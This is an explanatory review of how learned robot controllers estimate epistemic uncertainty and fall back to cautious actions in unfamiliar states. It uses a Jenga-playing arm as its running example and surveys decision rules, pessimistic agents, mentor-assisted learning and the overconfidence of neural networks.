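# Uncertainty Estimates and Cautious Defaults in Learned Robot Controllers

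## Robot controllers and the states they were not trained on

A robot controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into movement. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, using equations for the machine and its surroundings. Many controllers now come from machine learning, in which engineers record a robot at work or let it practise, then fit a neural network to the results. Learned controllers can handle jobs that are very hard to describe with equations, such as folding laundry or pulling a block out of a wobbly tower. Their weakness is that training data can't cover every situation a robot will meet. One proposed remedy is for the controller to estimate its own uncertainty and act cautiously when that estimate is high.

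*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety system for a robot arm that plays Jenga, a game in which the player takes a wooden block from a tower and places it on top without knocking the tower down. The arm had one camera on its wrist and a second camera off to the side. The training data consisted of 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures, and 150 runs of random movement in which the arm touched nothing. Ninety failures cover few of the ways a tower can fall. An arm like this might face a tower that leans, perhaps because the last player dragged a block sideways, when none of the 720 runs contains a similar lean.

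### From observation to action

The *state* is the whole physical situation, including each block's position and weight, how tightly the neighbouring blocks hold it, and the positions of the arm's joints. The controller receives only *observations*, which are camera images, joint angles and sometimes touch readings. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contacts uncertain. Two towers can therefore look the same in an image even though the middle block is loose in one and supports everything above it in the other.

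A *policy* is the learned function that turns observations into actions. For the arm, an action is a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. In imitation learning, people steer the arm through the task and the network learns to reproduce their actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on observation-action pairs. It can go wrong when demonstrators approach an object from different sides, because the average of two good approaches can be a bad one, as Quartey (2026) describes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. Many current policies therefore learn a distribution of possible movements and draw one from it.

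Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. An engineer writes a function that gives the robot a numerical reward at each step. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Much of the practice happens in simulation, because real attempts are slow and break things. The data cover the states that the robot reached during practice, and training does not protect anything the reward leaves out.

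A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected return from a given state onwards. A *safety critic* is similar, but it estimates the probability that an action in a given state leads to failure. "Failure" means whatever somebody labelled as failure in the training data. For the Jenga arm, the natural label is a fallen tower.

Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a network pretrained on large collections of images and text, and it follows written instructions such as "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk" (*VLAMotor*, 2026). Some VLAs pass images, instruction and joint readings through a single network that outputs actions. Others use one network to break the instruction into simple steps and another to carry them out. Pretraining widens the range of things a VLA can recognise. The pretraining data may well include photographs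 of leaning towers, but it won't include motor commands for pulling blocks out of them. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that recognising a new cup is not enough for a robot to grip it.

A *world model* is a learned simulator. It predicts what will follow from the current situation and a candidate action, often in a compressed internal code rather than full images. A robot arm can use it to simulate a pull before making one.

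### Filters and fallbacks

A *safety filter* checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces it if the action looks unsafe. The filter has to look beyond an action's immediate effects. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent disaster. For example, if the arm has just worked loose the one block that held the tower up, every movement available to it ends in a collapse, even though nothing has fallen yet.

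Seo and colleagues handle this with a safety value, which does a safety critic's work on a scale of distance instead of probability. Leaving out a discount factor, the value V of a situation z obeys

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is a learned score that is zero or below when the situation already counts as a failure, and z′ is the situation that the world model predicts after the action. V is the lowest score in the best future the robot can still achieve. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. An ordinary return would add up the scores, so a long run of good steps could outweigh one failure.

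The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the filter checks the safety value of that result. If the value exceeds a small margin, the arm carries out the action; otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. The filter works the same way when a person proposes actions by remote control, as in one of the Jenga tests. But both the safety values and the predictions are learned from those 720 runs, so the filter can be as unreliable as the policy it supervises when the tower leans.

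A *fallback* is what the robot does in place of its normal action, such as stopping, backing away, or asking a person for help. In a system that acts on uncertainty, the fallback takes over when the uncertainty score rises above a *threshold*. A low threshold leads to *false alarms*, in which the robot is cautious when acting was safe, while a high one leads to *missed dangers*, in which it acts when acting was unsafe. The fallback can also cause harm. Gao and colleagues note that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall over, and an arm that stops with a block halfway out of a tower may leave the tower at its least stable.

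### How a robot leaves its data behind

A state is *unfamiliar*, or out-of-distribution, when the training data cover it poorly. This is a matter of degree, since no two camera images are identical. It also depends on whether one means the physical state or the robot's observation of it. A coloured lamp makes the images of an ordinary block tower look strange but does not change how the tower behaves. If one of the blocks is cracked, the tower can behave strangely even though the images look normal.

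*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Some of it has causes outside the robot. Gao and colleagues report a test of one VLA that used a single external camera, in which changes to the camera's viewpoint cut the success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) describes how the object may also move while the robot is acting, even if the robot has made no mistake.

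The robot also causes some of the shift itself. Suppose the gripper closes two millimetres off centre, so the block twists a little as it slides out and turns the tower with it. The next image shows a twisted tower, which is rare in the data because the demonstrators pulled straight. The data also contains few examples of recovering from such mistakes, because skilled demonstrators seldom make them. The policy's output is therefore closer to a guess, so the next pull is probably worse, and the image after that is even less like the training data.

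Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how these *compounding errors* can grow with the length of a task. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in states the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake can take the robot into states the expert does not visit, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong. Each of the T steps therefore has probability ε of causing up to T further mistakes, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

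Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions, adds those labels to the data and trains again. The bound then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the bound no longer grows quadratically with T. The bound is weak for a robot playing Jenga, because even the expert cannot recover once the tower collapses.

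Counting mistakes suits a policy that picks from a list of moves, but an arm's commands are continuous, and every one of them is slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error in execution can then exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away if left alone. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands did better over time than every learned policy they tried. The theorem is limited to smooth policies with little or simple randomness, and to specially constructed problems. It need not hold for policies that commit to several actions at a time or draw from a rich distribution of actions, and plain behaviour cloning does well if the expert's data are spread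 widely enough.

The importance of compounding errors in present-day robots is less settled. Current policies commonly output a short sequence of actions and carry out part of it, sometimes for as long as a second, before taking a new observation. The usual justification is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to build up. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that compounding errors do matter, but that in a simulated assembly task they had much less influence than the fact that demonstrators act partly from memory, while most policies receive only the last frame or two. Engineers may therefore have attributed too much to compounding errors. These errors can still have physical consequences, and *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, lists collision and rollover among them.

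### Missing knowledge and chance

A model's prediction of what a pull will do can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. In the leaning tower example, the arm's model has no data for that lean, and a few hundred recorded pulls on leaning towers would help a great deal.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or real ambiguity, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Suppose an upright tower, like those that fill the training set, contains a block whose tightness no camera can show. If three in ten such blocks stick, the best prediction any model can make from the picture is a 30% chance of sticking, and ten thousand more runs would not improve it. A gentle test push might reveal whether the block sticks, but only by giving the robot a new observation.

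### Unfamiliar, uncertain, failing, harmful

The system that Seo and colleagues built counts a predicted step as a failure when its epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold, just as it counts a collapse as a failure. They chose this deliberately and describe the uncertainty as a stand-in for hazards missing from the data. However, this treats four things as one, even though they can occur separately: the state is unfamiliar, the model is uncertain, the task will fail, and someone or something will be hurt.

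Whether the tower's lean is unfamiliar depends only on the tower and the 720 runs, so the network may well output a confident answer even when the lean is unfamiliar. If its internal code cannot represent a leaning tower, it can encode the image as "upright" and predict a clean pull. Seo and colleagues show this happening with a simulated car. When the car's imagined path entered a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, the world model's next images showed the car jumping out of the region to a safe spot. A check on the predicted image alone would have found nothing odd.

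Even when the model is right to be uncertain, the pull may still work, because uncertainty describes the model's prediction rather than the physics of the block. The block might sit on the side the tower leans away from, carry almost no weight, and slide straight out.

A robot pulling a wooden block from a tower may knock the tower over. It has then failed its task, but if no one is nearby and nothing breaks, it has caused no harm. Gao and colleagues distinguish a *hazard*, which is a condition that may cause harm, from *risk*, which is how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also point out that one well-known system for requesting human help uses a "risk" estimate that measures the chance of failing the task, not the chance of physical harm.

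A robot can also fail in a familiar state, or cause harm while completing its task. An upright tower that looks like hundreds in the training data can still fall, because a model's predictions can be wrong even in familiar states, a limitation that Seo and colleagues acknowledge. The arm can also pull out its block perfectly and lay it on top but hit a bystander with its elbow on the way, and the task's scoring would still record a success.

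If a small child's hand were at the foot of the leaning tower, out of view of both cameras, the observations would be the same as before. The controller would therefore compute the same uncertainty score and make the same pull, but this time the collapse would hurt the child.

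## The argument for caution in unfamiliar states

When a robot arm trained on upright block towers faces a leaning one, it could pull a block anyway or stop and call someone over. The argument for stopping has five premises, any of which could be false.

1. Unfamiliar states carry a higher risk of grave or irreversible loss than familiar ones. Accident records would refute this if robots did as much damage in situations their training covered well, or if their failures in strange situations were mostly harmless, like a dropped block.
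2. The robot can tell when it is in an unfamiliar state. This is false if its uncertainty scores look the same for leaning towers as for upright ones.
3. The robot's estimate follows the danger closely enough to act on. A detector could pick out every unfamiliar state and still fail here, by giving a new tablecloth a higher score than a tower that is about to fall.
4. A less dangerous action is available. This is false if stopping, in the states where the robot would stop, causes as much harm as carrying on.
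5. The loss avoided exceeds the work forgone. This is false for a robot that stops every few minutes to prevent a cheap accident that hardly ever happens.

Whether the argument for caution holds depends on the robot and its surroundings. It may hold for a surgical robot but fail for a robot vacuum cleaner.

### A rule for one decision

Let p be the probability that an action ends in disaster, D the cost of the disaster, and h the cost of holding back. Acting has an expected cost of pD, so the robot should act only if

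pD < h, which is the same as p < h/D.

If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a pause, the robot acts only when p is below 1%. At 3%, the expected harm from acting is three times the harm from pausing. The robot should therefore pause even when it estimates a 98% chance that the tower will stay up.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies this old rule to robots that must execute, question or refuse a person's instruction. Derner assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 1 to asking an unneeded question. Questioning an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2, because the person may insist and lead the robot to execute it. If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

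The simple rule treats holding back as safe. If holding back leads to disaster with probability q, the robot should act when (p − q)D < h, so it has no reason to hold back when doing so is as dangerous as acting. In the example, a q of 0.5% raises the limit on p from 1% to 1.5%.

The loss D also depends on whether the robot can undo an action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if it is reversible, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. For example, nudging a block by a millimetre is usually easier to undo than pulling it out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an estimate has to arrive while recovery is still possible, and that a model can produce a useful warning that the rest of the system fails to act on.

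Under this rule, unfamiliarity matters only through its effect on p. Suppose the arm has ten equally credible models of the tower. The chance of collapse is 0.1% under nine of them and 5% under the tenth. The average is 0.59%, so the arm should pull. An arm that planned for the worst of the ten models would stop. Much of the theory of cautious agents concerns whether to act on the average estimate or the worst one.

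The rule also considers each action separately. An arm that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding disaster throughout. If the owner can pay for disasters and carry on, acting breaks even with pausing, since one disaster costs the same as 100 pauses. But acting is worse than pausing if the first disaster makes it impossible to continue.

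### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, because an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

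Even so, they proved that for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The first step of the proof is that the agent must try everything infinitely often. If it gave up on a course of action after n tries, it would be neglecting a possible world that matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. And if a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

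The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world gives near-maximal reward forever. It also concerns agents that rule out no computable world in advance and never stop exploring, unlike an arm that copies demonstrations. It is a strong argument against learning about towers by trying every possible pull on real ones, at least where some pulls do permanent damage. The theorem does not establish how many unfamiliar states contain such traps, which is an empirical question.

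### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans for bad cases. The agent holds a list of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it gathers experience. At each step it shortlists the most probable models until they hold more than a share β of the total probability. It then looks for the policy π that achieves

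max over π of min over shortlisted models ν of V(π, ν)

where V is the expected discounted reward. With β at 0.95, the agent disregards at most the least likely 5%. It can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, who is a person or a policy that engineers already trust. It does so when the mentor might earn much more reward, or when every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. For any event E, we can construct a copy of the true world model in which all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. The two models make the same predictions until then, so no evidence gathered before E can rule out the copy. If β is high enough to keep the copy on the shortlist, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero,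 so the agent does something else or defers.

The probability that the agent itself causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the copy. If w is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 to bring this bound down to 1%.

The proof assumes that the agent's list of models includes the true world and its doctored copies, and that real rewards never fall to zero. It offers no protection against a mentor who causes the disaster. The calculation is intractable for any rich list of models. The guarantee also covers welcome events that have never happened before, not only disasters. Successfully taking a block from a leaning tower for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic arm would leave it to the mentor.

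*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to put a ceiling on the probability of harm, which could then serve as p in the one-step rule. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds

max over theories i of P(i | data) × P(harm | i, data) / (δ × P₀)

where P₀ is the probability that the true theory had at the start. Suppose δ is 5% and P₀ is 10%. A theory that now has only a 1% probability but predicts certain collapse then gives a ceiling of 200%, which is useless. To bring the ceiling below 1%, the product of probability and predicted harm has to be under 1 in 20,000 for every theory. A robot that used this version as its p would spend a lot of time standing still.

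### Doubt about the objective

A robot can predict exactly what an action will do and still have no reliable measure of whether the result is good. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose reward function for a robot crossing grass and dirt rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. Alice never thought of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into it.

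Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the reward Alice really wanted. They assume that she tends to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ × G)

Here G measures how well the resulting behaviour in training scores on the true reward, and a larger λ means a more skilful designer. The training environment had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples several candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them. In simple simulated maps with 5% lava, it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when Alice based her reward on a classifier that sorted every patch into her known terrain types. The classifier's labels are not a linear function of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder for the robot to infer both a suitable reward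 and how uncertain to be about it.

Doubt about the reward isn't enough to produce this behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which maximises the average over its candidate rewards acts exactly as if it were certain of their mean. The caution comes from planning for the worst candidate, which requires a reference point. The engineer's choice of that point largely determines which action counts as cautious. Suppose the arm can pull or wait. If every candidate gives waiting a value of zero, the arm pulls only when all of them favour pulling. If they give pulling a value of zero instead, the arm pulls unless all of them favour waiting.

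In their tests, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference point. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which may be missing in an unfamiliar state. The method also assumes that the reward has a simple, linear form and that the list of candidate rewards includes one close to the true reward. They acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything new will also avoid new things that are valuable.

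### Asking for help

An agent sometimes cannot work out the safe action by itself. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent can only guess which is which.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), set out the conditions under which a mentor solves the problem. Each action has a payoff equal to the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. It can ask the mentor what to do at any step, but it should need to ask less often over time.

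An agent that can ask a mentor only a limited number of questions provably cannot avoid catastrophe in general. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and assumes that advice about one region is useless in the others. If there are many more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run these risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

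The picture is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. Then there is an agent whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking falls towards zero. It follows a standard learning algorithm when the situation is close to one where the mentor recommended the same action, and otherwise it asks. The proof depends on an assumption called *local generalization*:

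|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. If the mentor approved a pull at two degrees of lean, the same pull should be almost as good at 2.1 degrees. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current situation is from those it has asked about. The theorem therefore assumes that the robot can detect unfamiliar states.

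The mentor is also better than most real ones because its answers arrive before anything else happens. With a real mentor, a tower that has started to topple may fall before the answer comes. The modeled mentor's advice depends only on what the agent can observe, so the model excludes a person who notices a child's hand that both cameras have missed.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, but progress can also be slow. In the paper's catastrophe result, halving the guaranteed rate of asking for help takes 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For n = 10, that is about four million times as many. Real robots may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot will need less help within its working life.

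### Whether a cautious agent can learn

One objection to caution is that it can keep a robot ignorant. Suppose a controller has to bring an error x to zero, and a command u changes the error to x + bu. The controller doesn't know b, but its estimate has mean m and variance σ². The command that minimises the expected squared error is

u = −mx / (m² + σ²)

With m = 1 and σ = 3, this is a tenth of the command the controller would give if it were certain of b. The controller learns little about b from such a small command, so the uncertainty stays high and the next command is small too. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the extreme case, in which caution prevents learning altogether. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

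Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which an agent stops exploring for good. It can always collect a reward of 1/2, or it can try an action that has yielded nothing so far but might one day yield 1. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. They consider this behaviour reasonable, which seems right if a failed attempt might destroy the agent.

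The usual reply is that a cautious agent can learn from a mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. It can even outperform the mentor, as in one example where the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward. But these results hold only in the limit, and they don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up.

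Another reply is that cautious actions can be informative. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) proposes training an agent in many simulated environments, where accidents do no harm, so that its model learns to estimate its own uncertainty. The agent then acts cautiously in the real environment and uses the new data to improve the model. This could work for an arm that gently pushes a block it is unsure about, but an arm whose only cautious action is to stop would learn very little about leaning towers.

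### Conservative for which loss

The instruction "be conservative" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the loss. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that, in safety assessments of self-driving cars, an assumption that is the worst case for one measure of safety can be optimistic for another.

For example, suppose an engineer using this method is 90% sure that a robot has at most 1 serious accident per 10,000 actions, and has no view about how bad the rate is otherwise. The robot then completes 1,000 actions without an accident. To be conservative, the engineer makes the worst possible assumption about the remaining 10%.

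If the engineer wants to know how confident to be that the rate is no higher than 2 in 10,000, the worst assumption puts the missing 10% just above 2 in 10,000, because 1,000 clean actions do little to rule out a rate that low. The confidence is then 91%. If the engineer instead wants the expected accident rate, the worst assumption puts the missing 10% at about 11 in 10,000, which gives an expected rate of 1.4 in 10,000. Using 11 in 10,000 to calculate the confidence would give 96%, which is too optimistic. Reusing the worst case from a different question can only make an answer too optimistic, never too pessimistic, because no assumption gives a worse answer than the question's own worst case.

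Whether a robot's action is cautious depends on what it is meant to protect. Suppose a robot arm has pulled a block halfway out of a tower while a person is reaching past the arm. Holding still may be the best way to protect the tower, while letting go and withdrawing may be the best way to protect the person. Someone has to decide which matters more before either action can be called cautious.

### Learning when to be cautious

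Engineers could avoid specifying a cautious action for every situation if the robot could discover one from experience. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested this with images of handwritten digits. Naming the right digit gave a reward of 1, and naming a wrong one gave 0. An eleventh action, which stood for asking for help, always gave 0.25, but the researchers didn't tell the system that this action was special. They trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards, then showed the system pictures of clothes.

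The networks agreed about the eleventh action, asking for help, and disagreed about the others. A policy that planned for the worst case among 20 sampled networks asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures, against about 2% for a policy that trusted a single network. On ordinary digits, the worst-case policy asked for help 2% of the time. Its rate on clothing was so high because it planned for each picture separately; when it had to plan for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on 29%. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the training images, the effect disappeared because they had not seen enough to learn that asking for help is always rewarded.

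Another experiment used a simulated car. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one was penalised. When obstacles later appeared on the road, policies that planned for bad cases drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road. The learned caution therefore drew on bad experiences in the training data. If hitting an obstacle had never been penalised in training, the networks would have had no bad collisions to generalise from.

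In all of these tests, the effects of the system's actions were known and only the reward was uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that most practical uses would require dropping this restriction. For the arm facing a leaning tower, the penalty for a collapse may be clear, but it is uncertain whether the next pull will cause one.

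## Epistemic uncertainty and how a policy can estimate it

A robot arm that should stop in front of a leaning tower needs an uncertainty estimate that rises when its training data cover the situation poorly. Many policies assign probabilities to their actions, but training only fits those probabilities to the demonstrations. If no demonstration contains a leaning tower, training doesn't determine what the probabilities should be when the arm meets one.

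Some policies, such as OpenVLA, pick each action from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. The probability of the chosen action can stay high even when the policy is failing. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep choosing actions confidently after its gripper has missed the object, because imitation does not teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to put salad dressing into a basket. When the researchers removed the dressing, the policy still reached for the usual spot and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same movement as before.

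### Confidence far from the data

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace all others with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. From then on, the score for each class changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others normally grows without limit.

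A classifier usually turns its scores f into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class k) = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Suppose a network sorts blocks into "loose" and "tight", and at the edge of its training data the score for "loose" is 2 higher than the score for "tight", which gives a confidence of 88%. If that gap grows in proportion to distance, it is 20 at ten times the distance, and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction, under a mild condition that ordinary networks should meet. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would not catch these distant inputs.

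Policies usually output movements rather than classes, but they can have a similar problem. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the outputs of large ReLU networks approach straight lines in every direction from the origin. A motor command that rises with a sensor reading within the training data may therefore keep rising beyond it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) also measured a network that uses GELU, a smoother unit. Its output diverged on both sides, although the shape of a single GELU suggests that it should flatten on one.

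These results concern inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A photograph of a leaning tower is not far from the data in the theorem's sense. They also proved that a classifier built on distances to stored training points avoids overconfidence, since it approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. For ordinary networks, they added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers to them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class of a suitable form also prevents overconfidence far from the data. Both remedies for ordinary networks require an engineer to change how the network learns.

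### Different inputs with the same features

The *features* or *embedding* of an input are the numbers a network computes from it on the way to an output. *Feature collapse* happens when clearly different inputs end up with nearly the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. After that, no calculation on the features can show that the point was unusual.

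Robot training encourages a policy to discard visual differences that never changed the demonstrated action. The training loss depends on whether the policy outputs that action, so discarding those differences does not increase the loss. *FiberTune* (2026) makes this argument about VLAs. If the demonstrators pulled every block straight out, whether or not the tower leaned a little, the arm's features might contain no information about the lean. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with vision-language models that had received no robot training. Embeddings of three kinds of object formed separate clusters in those models but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. This evidence is only qualitative, because it comes from a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances.

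Feature collapse can make an uncertainty score useless while the network's ordinary accuracy looks fine. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then checked whether their uncertainty scores could pick out photographs of house numbers. They measured this with the *AUROC*, which is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance. One model scored 0.498, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar images correctly. A version with a constraint on its features scored 0.959. The constraint is

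a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(features of x, features of x′) ≤ b × distance(x, x′)

where a and b are positive constants. The left side prevents collapse, and the right side prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. Not all of the improvement need come from the constraint, because the constrained version also used a different kind of network. A second model reached 0.876 without the constraint, so collapse is a matter of degree. To enforce it, they limited how far each layer could stretch its inputs and added connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. An engineer who starts from an existing VLA would have to retrain it to get the same benefit.

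### Outputs that drift toward a constant

Networks do not always grow overconfident on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images and texts became less like the training data, predictions often drifted toward one fixed value. It was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, which is the best single output for a model that ignores its input:

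c* = the value of c that minimises the average of loss(c, y) over all training labels y

With squared error, c* is the average label. For a classifier, c* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so the prediction usually has low confidence. The drift toward c* appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions and two families of network.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to a small set of directions, those that training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves mostly the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these constants alone produced an output close to c*. The finding is compatible with the theorem about overconfidence because the theorem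 concerns inputs that move away without limit, whereas these experiments used real images and texts.

An engineer can exploit the drift by making the constant a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each of ten class labels and for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, the reward for each label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is less than 0, so a model whose predictions drift toward the averages abstains. Their model abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

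The same rewards would give a worse default for the Jenga arm. Its data contain 480 successes and 90 failures, excluding runs in which it touched nothing. The average reward for pulling would be (480 − 4 × 90)/570, or about 0.21, higher than the 0 for stopping, so a network that drifted toward that average would pull. The penalty for a failure would have to exceed 480/90, or about 5.3, for stopping to become the default, and raising the penalty would also make the arm stop more often at familiar towers.

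The drift also has exceptions. Predictions moved away from the constant when the researchers altered images to fool the network, and when they added speckled noise to photographs in a model that estimated people's ages. That model predicted higher ages as the noise increased, so Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. They left imitation learning and Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, for later work.

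*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that language models also have a default response to unfamiliar questions. This default followed the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data, rather than the average answer across all the data. If vision-language-action models behave the same way, an engineer might be able to set their default by pairing a few unfamiliar scenes with a cautious action.

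The most direct robot test is less encouraging. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a sequence of actions remains. When shown unfamiliar images, including pictures of a cat and a dog, the policy almost exactly replayed one or two of the movements from its training data. Its default was therefore a complete grasping movement, which would have given an onlooker no sign that anything was wrong. The paper attributes this to memorisation of a small dataset, so the result may not hold for policies trained on much more data.

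### The spread of one policy's outputs

The cheapest uncertainty score is the spread of a policy's own output distribution. A common measure is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible action. The entropy is zero if one action has all the probability, 1 bit if two actions are equally likely, and 4 bits if 16 are. For a VLA like OpenVLA, calculating the entropy adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

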